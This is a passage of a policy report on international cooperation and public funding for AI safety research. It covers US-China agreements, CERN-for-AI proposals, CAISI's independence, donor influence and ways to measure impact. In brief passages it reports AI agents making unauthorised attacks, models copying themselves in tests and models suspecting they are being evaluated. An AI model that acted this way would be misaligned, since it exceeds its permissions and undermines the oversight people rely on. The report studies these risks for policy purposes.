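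Both governments then announced a continuing dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two statements. The wording is nearly identical, except that the American version refers to "super intelligence" instead of AI, a term Trump dislikes. Neither passage defines an incident, sets a deadline for reporting one or mentions joint research. If an American company's test agents broke into a Chinese company's computers, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face, officials could not tell from these texts whether they had to notify Beijing.

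Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed to establish "minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), and discussed superintelligence without settling on a definition. The United States had tightened its limits on exports of advanced AI chips to China shortly before the meeting.

The next day the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two governments had reached a more specific agreement, that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The governments released no written statement of this promise, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither has explained how it will work. "Involved" could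 describe both an officer who approves 100 computer-selected targets in an hour and one who spends a day on a single target. In November 2024, Biden and Xi had made a narrower promise, that people would control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House put it in writing.

These talks could still help researchers. If both governments shared the technical causes of each incident, laboratories in either country could check for the same fault. But someone would first have to specify which facts each side must provide.

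### Chinese public research

China has several public bodies that study catastrophic risk from AI, but no single institute like AISI. Belfield (2024) reported in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that by September 2024 the Communist Party had committed to establishing one. He thought an existing state research academy might take on the role. Instead, a group of institutions that included Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory presented the China AI Safety and Development Association at the Paris summit in February 2025. The association gives foreign institutes a point of contact, but its member institutions do most of the research.

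The state-supported Shanghai AI Laboratory has done some of the most relevant work. In July 2025 its researchers tested recent models for seven kinds of danger, including help with biological weapons, deception, self-replication and collusion between AI systems. They set a warning level and a higher "red line" for each danger. Some models passed a warning level, but none crossed a red line. The list of dangers is very similar to AISI's, which suggests that scientists in the two countries have similar concerns.

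Researchers at Fudan, a public university in Shanghai, reported in December 2024 that two openly available models could copy themselves without human help. One succeeded in half of the trials and the other in 90%. The models started with access to their own files and to a computer that could run the copy, so they did not have to steal anything or get past any defences. AISI tested the same danger with different tasks, and the highest success rate it recorded in 2025 was 60%. Because the tests differed, these figures don't show which country's models are more dangerous. The network's common methods are meant to solve this problem, but China is not a member.

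China does not publish a total for its spending on this research, so comparisons with British or American budgets would be guesswork. Access to models is also uneven. Many leading Chinese models are open, so foreign scientists can examine them without asking permission. The strongest American models are closed, and their developers generally do not offer them in China. Chinese scientists therefore know less about the systems that may worry them most.

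### What rivals can share

Two rival governments can cooperate on research if each gains more from the other's safety than it loses by revealing the result. The network's Canadian member has proposed a useful rule under which evaluators disclose the purpose and method of a test but withhold dangerous details, such as questions about weapons and techniques that have defeated safeguards.

| Finding | What a rival could do with it | Sensible arrangement |
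|---|---|---|
| How to score and record a test | Run better tests | Publish |
| Why an agent escaped a test environment | Repair the same fault, or exploit it elsewhere | Warn the other side privately, then publish after repairs |
| Ways to monitor agents | Run agents more safely, including military ones | Publish the general methods |
| Test questions about biological weapons | Learn which steps are hardest | Share conclusions only |
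| Training methods that make models more reliable | Build better products and weapons | Decide case by case |
| Ways to check how a data centre is using its chips | Confirm that the other side is keeping an agreement | Develop together |

The last row may be the best subject for joint work, because neither country would trust equipment that the other had designed alone. In one idea Belfield describes, an inspector sends a mathematical puzzle to randomly chosen chips in a data centre. A free chip can answer in time, but one that is secretly training a model may not. The inspector learns only whether the chip is busy, not what it is computing, so the owner's secrets are safe.

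If a data centre secretly uses 5% of its chips for a forbidden training run, an inspector who checks 100 chips at random has a 99.4% chance of catching at least one of them. This assumes that the test works perfectly and that the inspector knows about every chip. But a government could hide a whole data centre, or alter the chips so that they passed the test while being used for training. Chinese and American engineers would be well placed to find such tricks in each other's designs without sharing any AI models.

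### Several proposals with one name

Some people have proposed going much further by creating a joint laboratory, often called a "CERN for AI". Governments founded CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, in 1954 to do research that no single country could afford. Wright, who compared CERN with the proposals for AI, warns that the analogy can make people falsely confident that they know how to build such an institution. Supporters disagree even about whether the laboratory would build frontier models.

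The AI Safety Project described by Ho and colleagues would have its own computers and engineers and would study models that the leading companies agreed to share. It would not compete with those companies. Governments, companies and independent experts could all take part. Britain and the United States would probably have to start the project, because countries disagree about the danger, but membership would widen so that developers everywhere used the results.

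In *Taking control*, Miotti and Wasil (2023) propose that governments ban everyone except a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) from training a model with more than 10^24 computing operations. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system that can match people at most intellectual work.) Regulators would supervise training above a lower threshold and leave smaller training runs alone. MAGIC would work in closed facilities on an isolated network, and could build more powerful systems only after its researchers had positive evidence that those systems would be safe. It would also run emergency drills to test how quickly officials could stop a training run or withdraw a model from use.

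The proposed limit is a hundredth of the threshold in California's SB 53. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, used about 20 times as much computing as the limit would allow. Enforcing it in 2026 would stop every leading company from training another frontier model. A fixed limit would also weaken with time, because better algorithms let developers train a model of the same ability with less computing.

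The European version is mainly an industrial project. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, endorsed the idea of a CERN for AI in 2024. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, then estimated in *CERN for AI* (Juijn, Pataki and colleagues) that a world-class developer would cost €30 billion to €35 billion over three years. The centre's *Why EU's AI development needs a CERN moment* compares this with a third of the budget of Horizon Europe, the EU's seven-year research programme. The project's supporters hope that Europe can win customers with AI that hospitals and power companies trust.

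The cost is more than €10 billion a year, roughly 150 times AISI's planned budget before the October 2026 increase but only about a seventh of what Microsoft planned to spend on infrastructure in 2025. Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues (2025) argue in *Building CERN for AI* that the Chinese company DeepSeek did well with modest resources, so the richest developer will not necessarily win. Even if they are right, a successful European developer would be one more competitor in the race to build powerful AI. It would reduce catastrophic risk only if its research on reliability spread to other companies or it took customers from less careful ones.

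Two other versions would start small and gradually bring in their competitors. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, proposes that a growing group of companies and countries first build data centres secure enough to stop the most capable hackers. They would then work out how to make very advanced AI safe, build it together and distribute the benefits around the world. He argues that a project far ahead of its rivals could slow down whenever it met a safety problem without losing its lead. Belfield suggests that the United States and its allies lead a partnership that would begin with a pilot, take over the remaining private projects and only later seek agreements with adversaries. China might see the early stages as an attempt to win the race, and speed up its own work.

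| Version | Who would build frontier models | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Project (Ho and colleagues) | Companies, as now | Companies sharing their models |
| MAGIC (Miotti and Wasil) | Only the joint body | A worldwide ban on everyone else |
| European developer (Petropoulos and colleagues) | The joint laboratory and companies, in competition | €30 billion to €35 billion and the ability to catch up |
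| Staged merger (Brundage) | A growing coalition of companies and countries | Rivals agreeing to merge |
| Allied partnership (Belfield) | The United States, its allies and their companies | American leadership and control of chips |

Some proposals combine a laboratory with an inspection agency. The Future of Life Institute (2024) outlined a scheme in which one facility would carry out all frontier training and an international agency would supervise how it shared the models. Only countries that accepted checks on their computing would be able to import large numbers of advanced chips.

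### Why CERN worked

CERN's founders had few commercial interests to protect. Nobody could sell a new particle, so governments could share discoveries without losing income, and companies didn't have to give up products. Frontier AI, by contrast, earns billions for the companies that build it. Commercial interests are similarly weak only in the safety research furthest from a product, such as the mathematics of alignment, methods for testing models and ways to verify agreements.

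Physicists also needed to share equipment. CERN's largest accelerator took over 10,000 scientists and engineers about a decade to design and build, and a partly built accelerator is useless. AI chips, however, are available in any quantity. Chatham House, a London think tank, points out that this would let a joint AI laboratory grow much faster than a physics project. But members would also have less reason to stay, because a country that quarrels with the others could leave and buy its own chips. Rising costs could make leaving harder. Belfield expected that, if trends continued, a frontier training run in 2030 would require hundreds of billions of dollars of investment, which few countries could afford.

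Limited access to frontier models holds safety researchers back more than a shortage of chips does. One laboratory representing 20 governments would have more leverage to obtain that access than 20 separate institutes, especially if some of those governments could make it a condition of selling AI in their markets. Shared access might give countries a reason to join an AI laboratory, as the accelerator did for CERN.

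CERN's founding agreement requires it to publish its results and forbids it from doing military work, so its members have no secrets to steal from one another. An international AI laboratory could publish most work on test methods and much of its interpretability research, but it would be reckless to publish in full attacks on safeguards or methods that make models much more powerful. Ho and colleagues propose that the laboratory publish safety findings and license commercially valuable inventions to members at an affordable price, as CERN does.

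CERN's voting rules would also cause problems. Each member state has one vote, and a simple majority decides most questions. Chatham House thinks this helps prevent one country or industry from dominating. But the United States would be unlikely to let a majority of smaller countries decide who may examine American models, and without those models the laboratory would have much less to study.

ITER, the international fusion experiment in France, shows that rivals can share a laboratory when the technology is far from commercial use. Its members include the United States, China and Russia. They signed their agreement in 2006, and under the schedule announced in 2024, research will not begin until 2034. A joint AI laboratory could buy chips much faster than ITER could build a reactor, but developers could easily release several generations of models while governments negotiated over contracts,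 staff and sites.

### Plans and incentives

Brundage thinks the biggest obstacle is that nobody has written a plan detailed enough to answer obvious doubts, especially about why companies and countries would join. The European proposal had the same problem in 2024, when its supporters at the International Centre for Future Generations called it "a concept in search of detailed recommendations".

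They have since supplied many of these. The 2025 blueprint by Petropoulos and colleagues uses a legal form that already exists in EU law. Programme directors would fund outside teams, much as DARPA does in the United States, and the laboratory would also have a large staff of its own. Member countries, which could include Britain, Switzerland and Canada from the start, would keep final control and take advice from two expert boards. Some of the money would come from licensing and from renting out computers. This is a serious answer, but it covers the version that requires the least from existing companies. Proposals to merge or replace those companies still lack a comparable plan.

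Companies have little reason to give a joint laboratory full access to their models, because a visiting researcher could copy a model's weights, train an imitation on its answers or learn how to build a similar one. Ho and colleagues suggest that the laboratory ask for less access. Evaluators can do much of their work by sending questions to a model that stays on the company's computers, and interpretability researchers can often use older models that are no longer commercially sensitive. Companies' own safety staff could hold joint appointments, which would let them work for the laboratory without leaving their companies.

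If companies still refuse, governments would have to require cooperation. Chatham House compares this with aerospace, where manufacturers must share safety information. Belfield proposes limiting access to advanced chips to those who take part in an international scheme. That could work on companies in countries that buy chips from the United States and its allies. It would work less well on China, which is making more of its own chips, and it gives the American government no reason to accept limits on American companies.

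### Leaks

A laboratory with many members has many people who could leak a dangerous method. Suppose 500 people know how to build its most powerful system, and each has a one-in-1,000 chance of leaking the method in a given year. The chance of at least one leak that year is 39%. If the laboratory divides the method into 25 parts and tells each part to 20 different people, a leak is just as likely, but a single leak would reveal only one of those parts.

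Ho and colleagues propose dividing information in this way, as does Brundage. This division makes mistakes harder to find, because few scientists see enough to check the whole project. Brundage adds that outsiders may not trust a project whose staff cannot see what it is doing. The problem is much smaller for a laboratory that does not build frontier models, since the most dangerous secrets would stay with those who already hold them.

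### Whether enforcement should come first

Some advocates of a treaty think a CERN for AI is a distraction. They argue that the world mainly lacks the political will to stop reckless developers, and that more research will not change this. They think the politically realistic version is a European laboratory that would trail the leading companies and do little for safety. They consider the most helpful versions, such as merging all the companies during a pause, very unlikely. They want governments to agree on forbidden uses and abilities first, then create an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency. The treaties that protect the ozone layer developed in roughly this order, with a general agreement in 1985 and stricter controls from 1987.

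This is a strong argument against spending €30 billion on a new developer in the name of safety, but a weaker one against joint research in general, because treaty inspectors need something to measure. By 1987 chemists could identify the gases that damaged the ozone layer and measure them in the air. A treaty banning AI systems capable of escaping human control would need a reliable test for that ability, and AISI's studies show that models often suspect when they are being tested. Inspectors would also need a way to check data centres without stealing secrets. While diplomats negotiated the treaty, the network's members could start a joint programme on these two problems for a tiny fraction of the cost of a frontier developer, and invite Chinese scientists to take part.

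### The case that pooled research cannot succeed

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute reject every version in which the joint laboratory builds smarter AI. In *Why not use international cooperation to build AI safely*, an essay on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they compare it to a collaboration of alchemists, who cannot turn lead into gold however many work together, because none of them knows how. Any joint project would also need a ban on everyone else's AI development to give it time, and they would prefer the ban without the project.

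Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that the people in charge could keep rejecting dangerous proposals. The director would face thousands of proposals over several decades, from enthusiastic scientists who promised a cure for cancer. If the laboratory received 100 dangerous proposals a year and wrongly approved one in 1,000, the chance of at least one such mistake in 20 years would be 86%. They point to the Chernobyl reactor test and the last flight of the space shuttle Challenger, which both went ahead after three earlier delays or failed attempts, when another postponement would have been embarrassing. They admit they are less sure about how institutions behave than about AI.

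Miotti and Wasil's proposal answers part of this argument, because it would pair MAGIC with a worldwide ban and require MAGIC to show that a system was safe before building it. But MAGIC's leaders would still have to judge the evidence under the pressure that Yudkowsky and Soares describe.

The alchemy comparison assumes that nobody can solve alignment in the time available. Many researchers disagree, and neither side can prove its case. Medieval alchemists failed to make gold, but after centuries of research into what matter is made of, physicists have made small amounts of it from other elements. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that the alchemists' failures did not kill everyone, so people could keep trying.

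Their objection is much weaker against a laboratory that studies existing models and never trains a more powerful one, because its director would have no launch to approve. Such a laboratory could also develop the inspection methods that a worldwide ban would need. Its founding treaty could limit the computing used in any one training run and require every member's consent to raise the limit. Any single government could then stop the laboratory from gradually becoming another frontier developer.

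## Keeping public research independent of politicians and companies

Other governments will rely on an institute's results only if they believe nobody changed or withheld them for political or commercial reasons. Politicians can influence a public research body through its budget and appointments. AI companies can influence it through access to their models, gifts, and the people they train and later rehire. The best-documented case of political control is that of CAISI, the American centre that tests AI models.

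### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI in October 2023, and a month later the Commerce Department created the US AI Safety Institute inside NIST, its standards agency. The institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 for access to their models, according to an online timeline by EA Crux Project. Donald Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. No law required the institute to exist, so its future then depended on the new commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick.

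Lutnick kept the institute but renamed it CAISI in June 2025. In *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, Mitchell (2026) quotes Lutnick's complaint that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". CAISI would still check that commercial models were secure, but it would also support American innovation, and these duties can conflict. Congress split up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 largely because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power.

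Congress gave the centre about $10 million in each of the fiscal years 2024 to 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* also counts half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, which brings the 2026 total to about $15 million. By Transformer's estimate, AISI had almost six times as much money as CAISI and more than three times as many staff. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told Congress in July 2026 that CAISI would benefit from more resources because the experts it needs can easily earn more in the private sector.

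### Two directors in four months

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to lead CAISI, but he lasted four days. A department official said only that the department had decided to go in a different direction. According to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, the Washington Post reported that the White House had Burns removed after realising that he had worked for Anthropic. Anthropic had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models, and the defence secretary had declared the company a supply-chain risk.

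The Post's explanation relies on unnamed sources, but the department has offered no other explanation. A government could reasonably worry about putting a company's recent employee in charge of testing that company's models. The government could have addressed this concern by keeping Burns out of decisions about Anthropic.

Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term, took over CAISI but resigned on 20 July. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment was always meant to be temporary (*Scoop*, 2026). In April, the Commerce Department had introduced Fall as "the next Director" without mentioning that his stay would be short. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head of CAISI as well. The department expected to announce a permanent director within weeks, but Raman was still doing both jobs in November.

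### What the June order changed

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) the main role in testing what frontier models can do in cyberattacks. The agencies had 60 days to set up a classified testing process, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. They also had to decide how capable a model must be to be covered, and design a voluntary framework for early access. Companies that take part can give the government a model up to 30 days before its wider release. The order expressly rules out any licensing requirement.

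The NSA's director decides when AI developers and researchers may see the classified assessments. According to its official page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, CAISI still leads unclassified evaluations and is directed to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The examples do not include loss of control, which AISI treats as a central subject.

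The new arrangement seems to have added little. CAISI already led a taskforce of experts from the NSA and several other departments to test models for security risks. The Brennan Center, a legal research institute, points out that CISA had lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials under Trump. The NSA has cyber expertise and secret intelligence that CAISI lacks, but the two could have worked together with CAISI still in the lead.

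### The halt to publication

A week after the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out the order. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the Journal named the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, as one of those officials. The Journal linked the instruction to growing fears that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. It also reported that some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. A White House spokeswoman replied that many agencies contribute to the president's AI agenda.

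The pause outlasted the 60 days, which ended on 1 August, but it was never complete. On 23 July, NIST published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), about a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. NIST also lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released a week after the Journal's story. The pause seems to have applied mainly to American models. CAISI's published evaluations had already concentrated on Chinese models before June, so the pause reinforced an existing imbalance.

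Selective publication can mislead people even when every report is accurate. Suppose CAISI tests ten American and ten Chinese models and finds that three in each group are dangerous. If it publishes only the Chinese results, the public will hear only about the three dangerous Chinese models.

Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, complained to Lutnick in August that the Kimi K3 report contained no figures on censorship. CAISI's November 2025 evaluation of an earlier Kimi model had included them, finding that the model agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points when questioned in Chinese and 7% in English. The omission is weak evidence of suppression, because the two institutes published the K3 report one week after the model's release and described it as preliminary.

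### Who the staff answer to

On 29 September, Trump ordered the government to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". CAISI then became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Two weeks later, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House and report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown that CAISI's leaders needed to be closer to decisions on AI. A Commerce official said Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross six months earlier to help manage the centre. If both accounts are right, an official who helped to stop CAISI's reports now supervises the people responsible for them.

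The Associated Press reported more details on 8 November. In ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), two former officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff, said CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre, but said that Trump had set up a Super Intelligence Force and asked his science advisers for a report on risks.

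Critics told the agency that the White House might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. There is no public evidence that it has, but an informal arrangement makes such interference hard to detect because nobody has to record who gave an instruction or why.

Others argued that closeness to the president could bring CAISI more influence and money, and events in June support that view. The Commerce Department used export controls to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. CAISI seems to have tested at least one of them a few days earlier, but Transformer reports that its evaluations had little influence on the decision, which resulted from a struggle among the president's advisers. AISI is also close to a head of government, and it has continued to publish results that embarrass powerful companies. An elected government is entitled to choose what its scientists study,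 but it is dangerous for the same people to also choose which results the public sees.

### The case for secrecy and the case for publication

Criminals could use a detailed evaluation to choose a model for an attack, and foreign spies could use it to decide which model to steal. The NSA may test models on unpatched software flaws or against copies of enemy networks, and a full report would expose both. Published test questions also lose their value, because developers can train models on the answers.

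Republican Senator Budd (2026) accepted many of these concerns in a June letter to Cairncross and Kratsios but asked them to let CAISI publish as much as possible. He argued that open findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's reports on security flaws in DeepSeek's models had helped American businesses avoid unsafe products. Publication also lets outsiders correct mistakes. In its May evaluation of DeepSeek V4, CAISI described its settings and first reproduced some of the developer's results, so other scientists could check whether different methods explained any difference in scores.

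Published data also let readers check what politicians say. When CAISI released its first DeepSeek evaluation in September 2025, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it showed "American AI dominates". Anyone who doubted this could read the results, but if the data had been secret, the public would have had only his summary.

The Kimi K3 report shows how much an institute can safely reveal. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, while the strongest American models completed 28.5. The American models also gained the highest level of control over their target in about 20 of 41 other tasks, while Kimi K3 never did. The American models were tested with their safeguards off. UK AISI and CAISI warned that the simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. These findings can help a hospital's security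 team judge the threat without explaining how to break in.

A sensible rule would make scores, general methods and known weaknesses public, but classify unrepaired flaws and any test that draws on intelligence. The NSA's director should not decide alone what to classify, because the NSA also breaks into foreign computers and may want to keep secret a flaw that a software company would want to repair.

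### Access to models and movement of staff

CAISI, like AISI, needs companies' permission to test unreleased models, so it might soften a report to make sure it is invited back. METR's admission about the drafting of its report on OpenAI's agents is the clearest sign that this can happen.

No comparable evidence exists for either public institute. Transformer found that OpenAI's and Anthropic's documents on GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities discovered by AISI. They list none from CAISI, but CAISI is much smaller and may have reported its findings privately, which outsiders can't easily check. In May 2026, CAISI signed new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). The Commerce Department removed the description of these agreements from its website the same month, without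 explanation.

The government may also come to depend on the companies for its standards. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, describes an accord between the White House and six frontier developers. Under the plan, the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, may let industry leaders set up their own body for safety and security standards. CAISI could then end up measuring models against thresholds their developers chose.

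Many people who know how to test frontier models learned how at the companies that build them. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, is CAISI's head of AI safety, and Kratsios wants more experts to come for "tours of duty". A researcher who expects to return to industry in two years has a reason not to anger future employers. No tester at CAISI or AISI is known to have favoured a former employer, and Burns left before making any decision critics could examine.

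American law already stops federal employees from working on matters that affect their own investments, but no law can remove the hope of a future job. A government could bar recruits from working on their old company's models for two years and make them wait before returning to that company. Such rules would hurt a centre as small as CAISI, because a former OpenAI researcher who can't examine OpenAI's models is much less useful, and some candidates would turn down the job.

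### Money and model credits

OpenAI's £5.6 million gift makes up about 21% of the £27 million in AISI's Alignment Project. Grant reviewers could therefore avoid projects that would show a donor's methods to be hopeless. AISI also tests OpenAI's models, and its testers could go easy on a company that funds their colleagues' work.

Months after accepting OpenAI's money, AISI published its unflattering study of GPT-6 Astra's unauthorised attacks, which is evidence that the money didn't stop it from publishing criticism of the company. Whether the money influenced which proposals AISI chose is harder to test, because AISI has not published the ones it rejected. OpenAI paid only for proposals that reviewers had already vetted, but future applicants may still tailor theirs to please it. Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost* lists Zico Kolter, a computer scientist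 who joined OpenAI's board in 2024, among the project's expert advisers, though that doesn't show that anyone favoured OpenAI.

Medicine has better data on how company funding affects research. A 2017 Cochrane review found that drug and device studies paid for by manufacturers reached favourable conclusions about a third more often than other studies. Standard checks on research methods did not explain the difference. Sponsors can get the answers they want by choosing which questions researchers ask, for example by comparing a new drug with a weak alternative. A funder of AI research should therefore worry about which projects never start at least as much as about errors in finished ones.

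Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab will rely on free model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. Its scientists may therefore prefer problems that suit those models, even when a cheaper specialised program would work better. They may also hesitate to announce that a donor's model gives bad biological advice. The lab is too new to have produced results to check for bias. The government could reserve some money for rival models and have the lab repeat important experiments on them. It should also ensure that no donor can veto a publication.

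### What Congress could put into law

| Proposal | Money for CAISI | Other provisions | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act | $20m a year, 2027 to 2032 | Establishes the centre in law and orders a study of moving it out of NIST | House Science Committee approved it on 25 June 2026 |
| Great American AI Act | $100m | Moves the centre out of NIST but keeps it in the Commerce Department; has it license private auditors for large developers | Discussion draft |
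| Senator Maria Cantwell's framework | – | Federal role in testing | Principles released in October 2026 |

The House Science Committee approved the first bill by 29 votes to none. It still needed to pass the full House and the Senate, and its sponsors will have to start again if it doesn't pass both before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. The bill would rename the body the Center for AI Security and Innovation, restoring its old initials. In Transformer's view, a clause overriding state AI laws had all but ended the second proposal's chances in this Congress. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) describes principles, not yet a bill, from the leading Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, which is a sign of interest in the Senate.

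A founding statute would stop a commerce secretary from abolishing CAISI on their own authority, but it would not guarantee that the centre could do its job. CISA, which Congress established by law in 2018, still lost staff to cuts.

Congress could also give the director a five-year term, longer than a president's, and allow dismissal only for misconduct. But the Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that Congress could not protect the single director of the consumer finance agency in this way. Courts might be more likely to allow this protection for the head of a research centre with no power to regulate. A weaker rule would require the president to explain a dismissal to Congress in advance. A similar law covers inspectors general, the government's internal watchdogs, but Trump dismissed more than a dozen of them in January 2025 without the required notice. A judge later found this unlawful but did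 not reinstate them. A fixed term also doesn't prevent the post from being left empty, so the law should name a career official who takes over automatically.

Funding is the hardest thing to protect. The first bill only authorizes $20 million, and Congress would still have to provide the money each year. Transformer reports that House rules prevented a higher figure because the Appropriations Committee had set a ceiling of $20 million. Congress could instead provide several years' funding at once. It long funded public broadcasting two years ahead to shield it from political pressure, but in July 2025 it took back about $1.1 billion it had already approved. A determined majority can still cut multi-year funding, but the cut is more visible and staff have time to prepare.

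### Publication duties, gift registers and a mix of funders

Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese models "as appropriate", which left officials free to publish none. A stronger rule would require CAISI to publish a summary for every model it tests within, say, 60 days of the model's release. Officials could remove specific details, but they could withhold a whole summary only if a panel with security clearance agreed. CAISI would also have to publish how many summaries it withheld. Companies might respond by volunteering fewer models for testing, so the rule would work best alongside a legal power to require access.

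A public register of gifts should cover model credits, free computing and staff on loan as well as cash, with the full terms of each. Readers of a favourable report on a company's model can then find out what that company gave. But disclosure doesn't remove bias, and readers still can't tell how far to discount the report's findings. Disclosure can even make a donor's influence seem acceptable because it is public.

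An institute with several funders can survive the loss of any one. The Alignment Project has 14 partners besides AISI, so no single company could close it by leaving. However, four of the 14 are OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, which share many interests. A government could cap the industry's combined share of the funding. Under a 25% cap, AI companies could give up to £6.75 million of the project's £27 million. OpenAI's gift would leave room for only £1.15 million from the other three, and the government would have to replace anything above that or fund fewer projects.

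## Checking whether the money made a difference

A government can choose its projects carefully, protect them from interference and still not know whether it has made anyone safer. Nobody can count the catastrophes that safety research prevented, whereas an economist studying a job-training scheme can count how many people find work.

Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 1% a year, and public research halves it. The chance of avoiding one for ten years is then 95%, compared with 90% if the research achieved nothing. After ten years without a catastrophe, an official who initially thought the research was equally likely to work or fail should be only 51% confident that it worked.

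Successful prevention is also easy to mistake for a false alarm. Before 2000, governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars fixing computers that might have misread the new year. Little went wrong, and people still argue about whether the repairs were necessary. Even when safety research is clearly useful, a company or donor might have paid for the same work a few months later if the government had not.

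### Measures of success, from weak to strong

Spending is the easiest thing to measure but the least informative. In its annual report for 2025/26, DSIT (2026) recorded £240 million for AISI over four years, a figure that would be the same even if every experiment failed.

Publications are slightly better, because they show that someone finished the work and they let other scientists check it. DSIT named AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* as a key achievement of the year. But the department's only numerical indicator for "technology you can trust", the goal that covered AISI's work, was the share of adults who had recently come across potentially harmful content or behaviour online (66% in mid-2025). That share would barely change if AISI helped to repair a dangerous flaw in every frontier model. None of the department's ten principal risks at the end of the year was about advanced AI causing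 a catastrophe, so its reporting system gave officials little reason to ask whether AISI was reducing that risk.

It means more when a company adopts a method, because its engineers must have thought it worth the trouble. The best-documented case is monitoring AI agents for misbehavior, which OpenAI and Anthropic began doing after AISI had started studying it. *Reflections on AISI* describes their monitors as "asynchronous", meaning they check an agent's actions without making it wait for approval. The timing is consistent with AISI having influenced the companies, but they might have built monitors anyway once their agents were working unsupervised for hours. An evaluator could ask the engineers which research they used, and check whether developers that had no contact with AISI started monitoring agents at the same time.

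AISI's influence is easier to trace through the use of Inspect, its free testing software. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that several other national institutes and independent evaluators use it. The paper also credits AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release. That count can rise because testers improve or because models get worse, so it is more useful to know how many flaws the developers fixed and whether the fixes withstood a second attack.

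Changed decisions are even stronger evidence, though it is hard to show what caused the change. On 29 November 2026, AISI wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. It also warned that current safety methods had "significant limitations" (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). Burnham quoted the letter to senior MPs the next day. He called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

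Few research institutes get such a quick response from a head of government, but the letter may have affected Burnham's timing and wording more than his policy. He had already said he would put AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, as the MP questioning him pointed out in the transcript *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). Burnham also told the MPs about evidence that AI had assisted a cyberattack on a government ministry the week before. An institute could get better evidence of its influence by asking ministers to write down their plans before it shows them a result.

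In the United States, CAISI's tests seem to have mattered much less. Transformer reports that the centre had only a minor role when the government delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

The strongest evidence would be a fall in the risk itself, but no programme has measured this directly. The closest substitute is the 40-fold difference that AISI found in the expert effort needed to break two models' safeguards. If the weaker safeguards took ten minutes to break, the stronger ones would take nearly seven hours, which would discourage a casual attacker but not a determined group. The difference applied only to certain kinds of malicious request, and AISI found vulnerabilities in every system it tested. The companies built the safeguards, so it is unclear how much public research contributed. Models also became much better at copying themselves in AISI's tests, so the danger from self-copying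 may have grown while the danger from misuse shrank.

### Comparing winners with near misses

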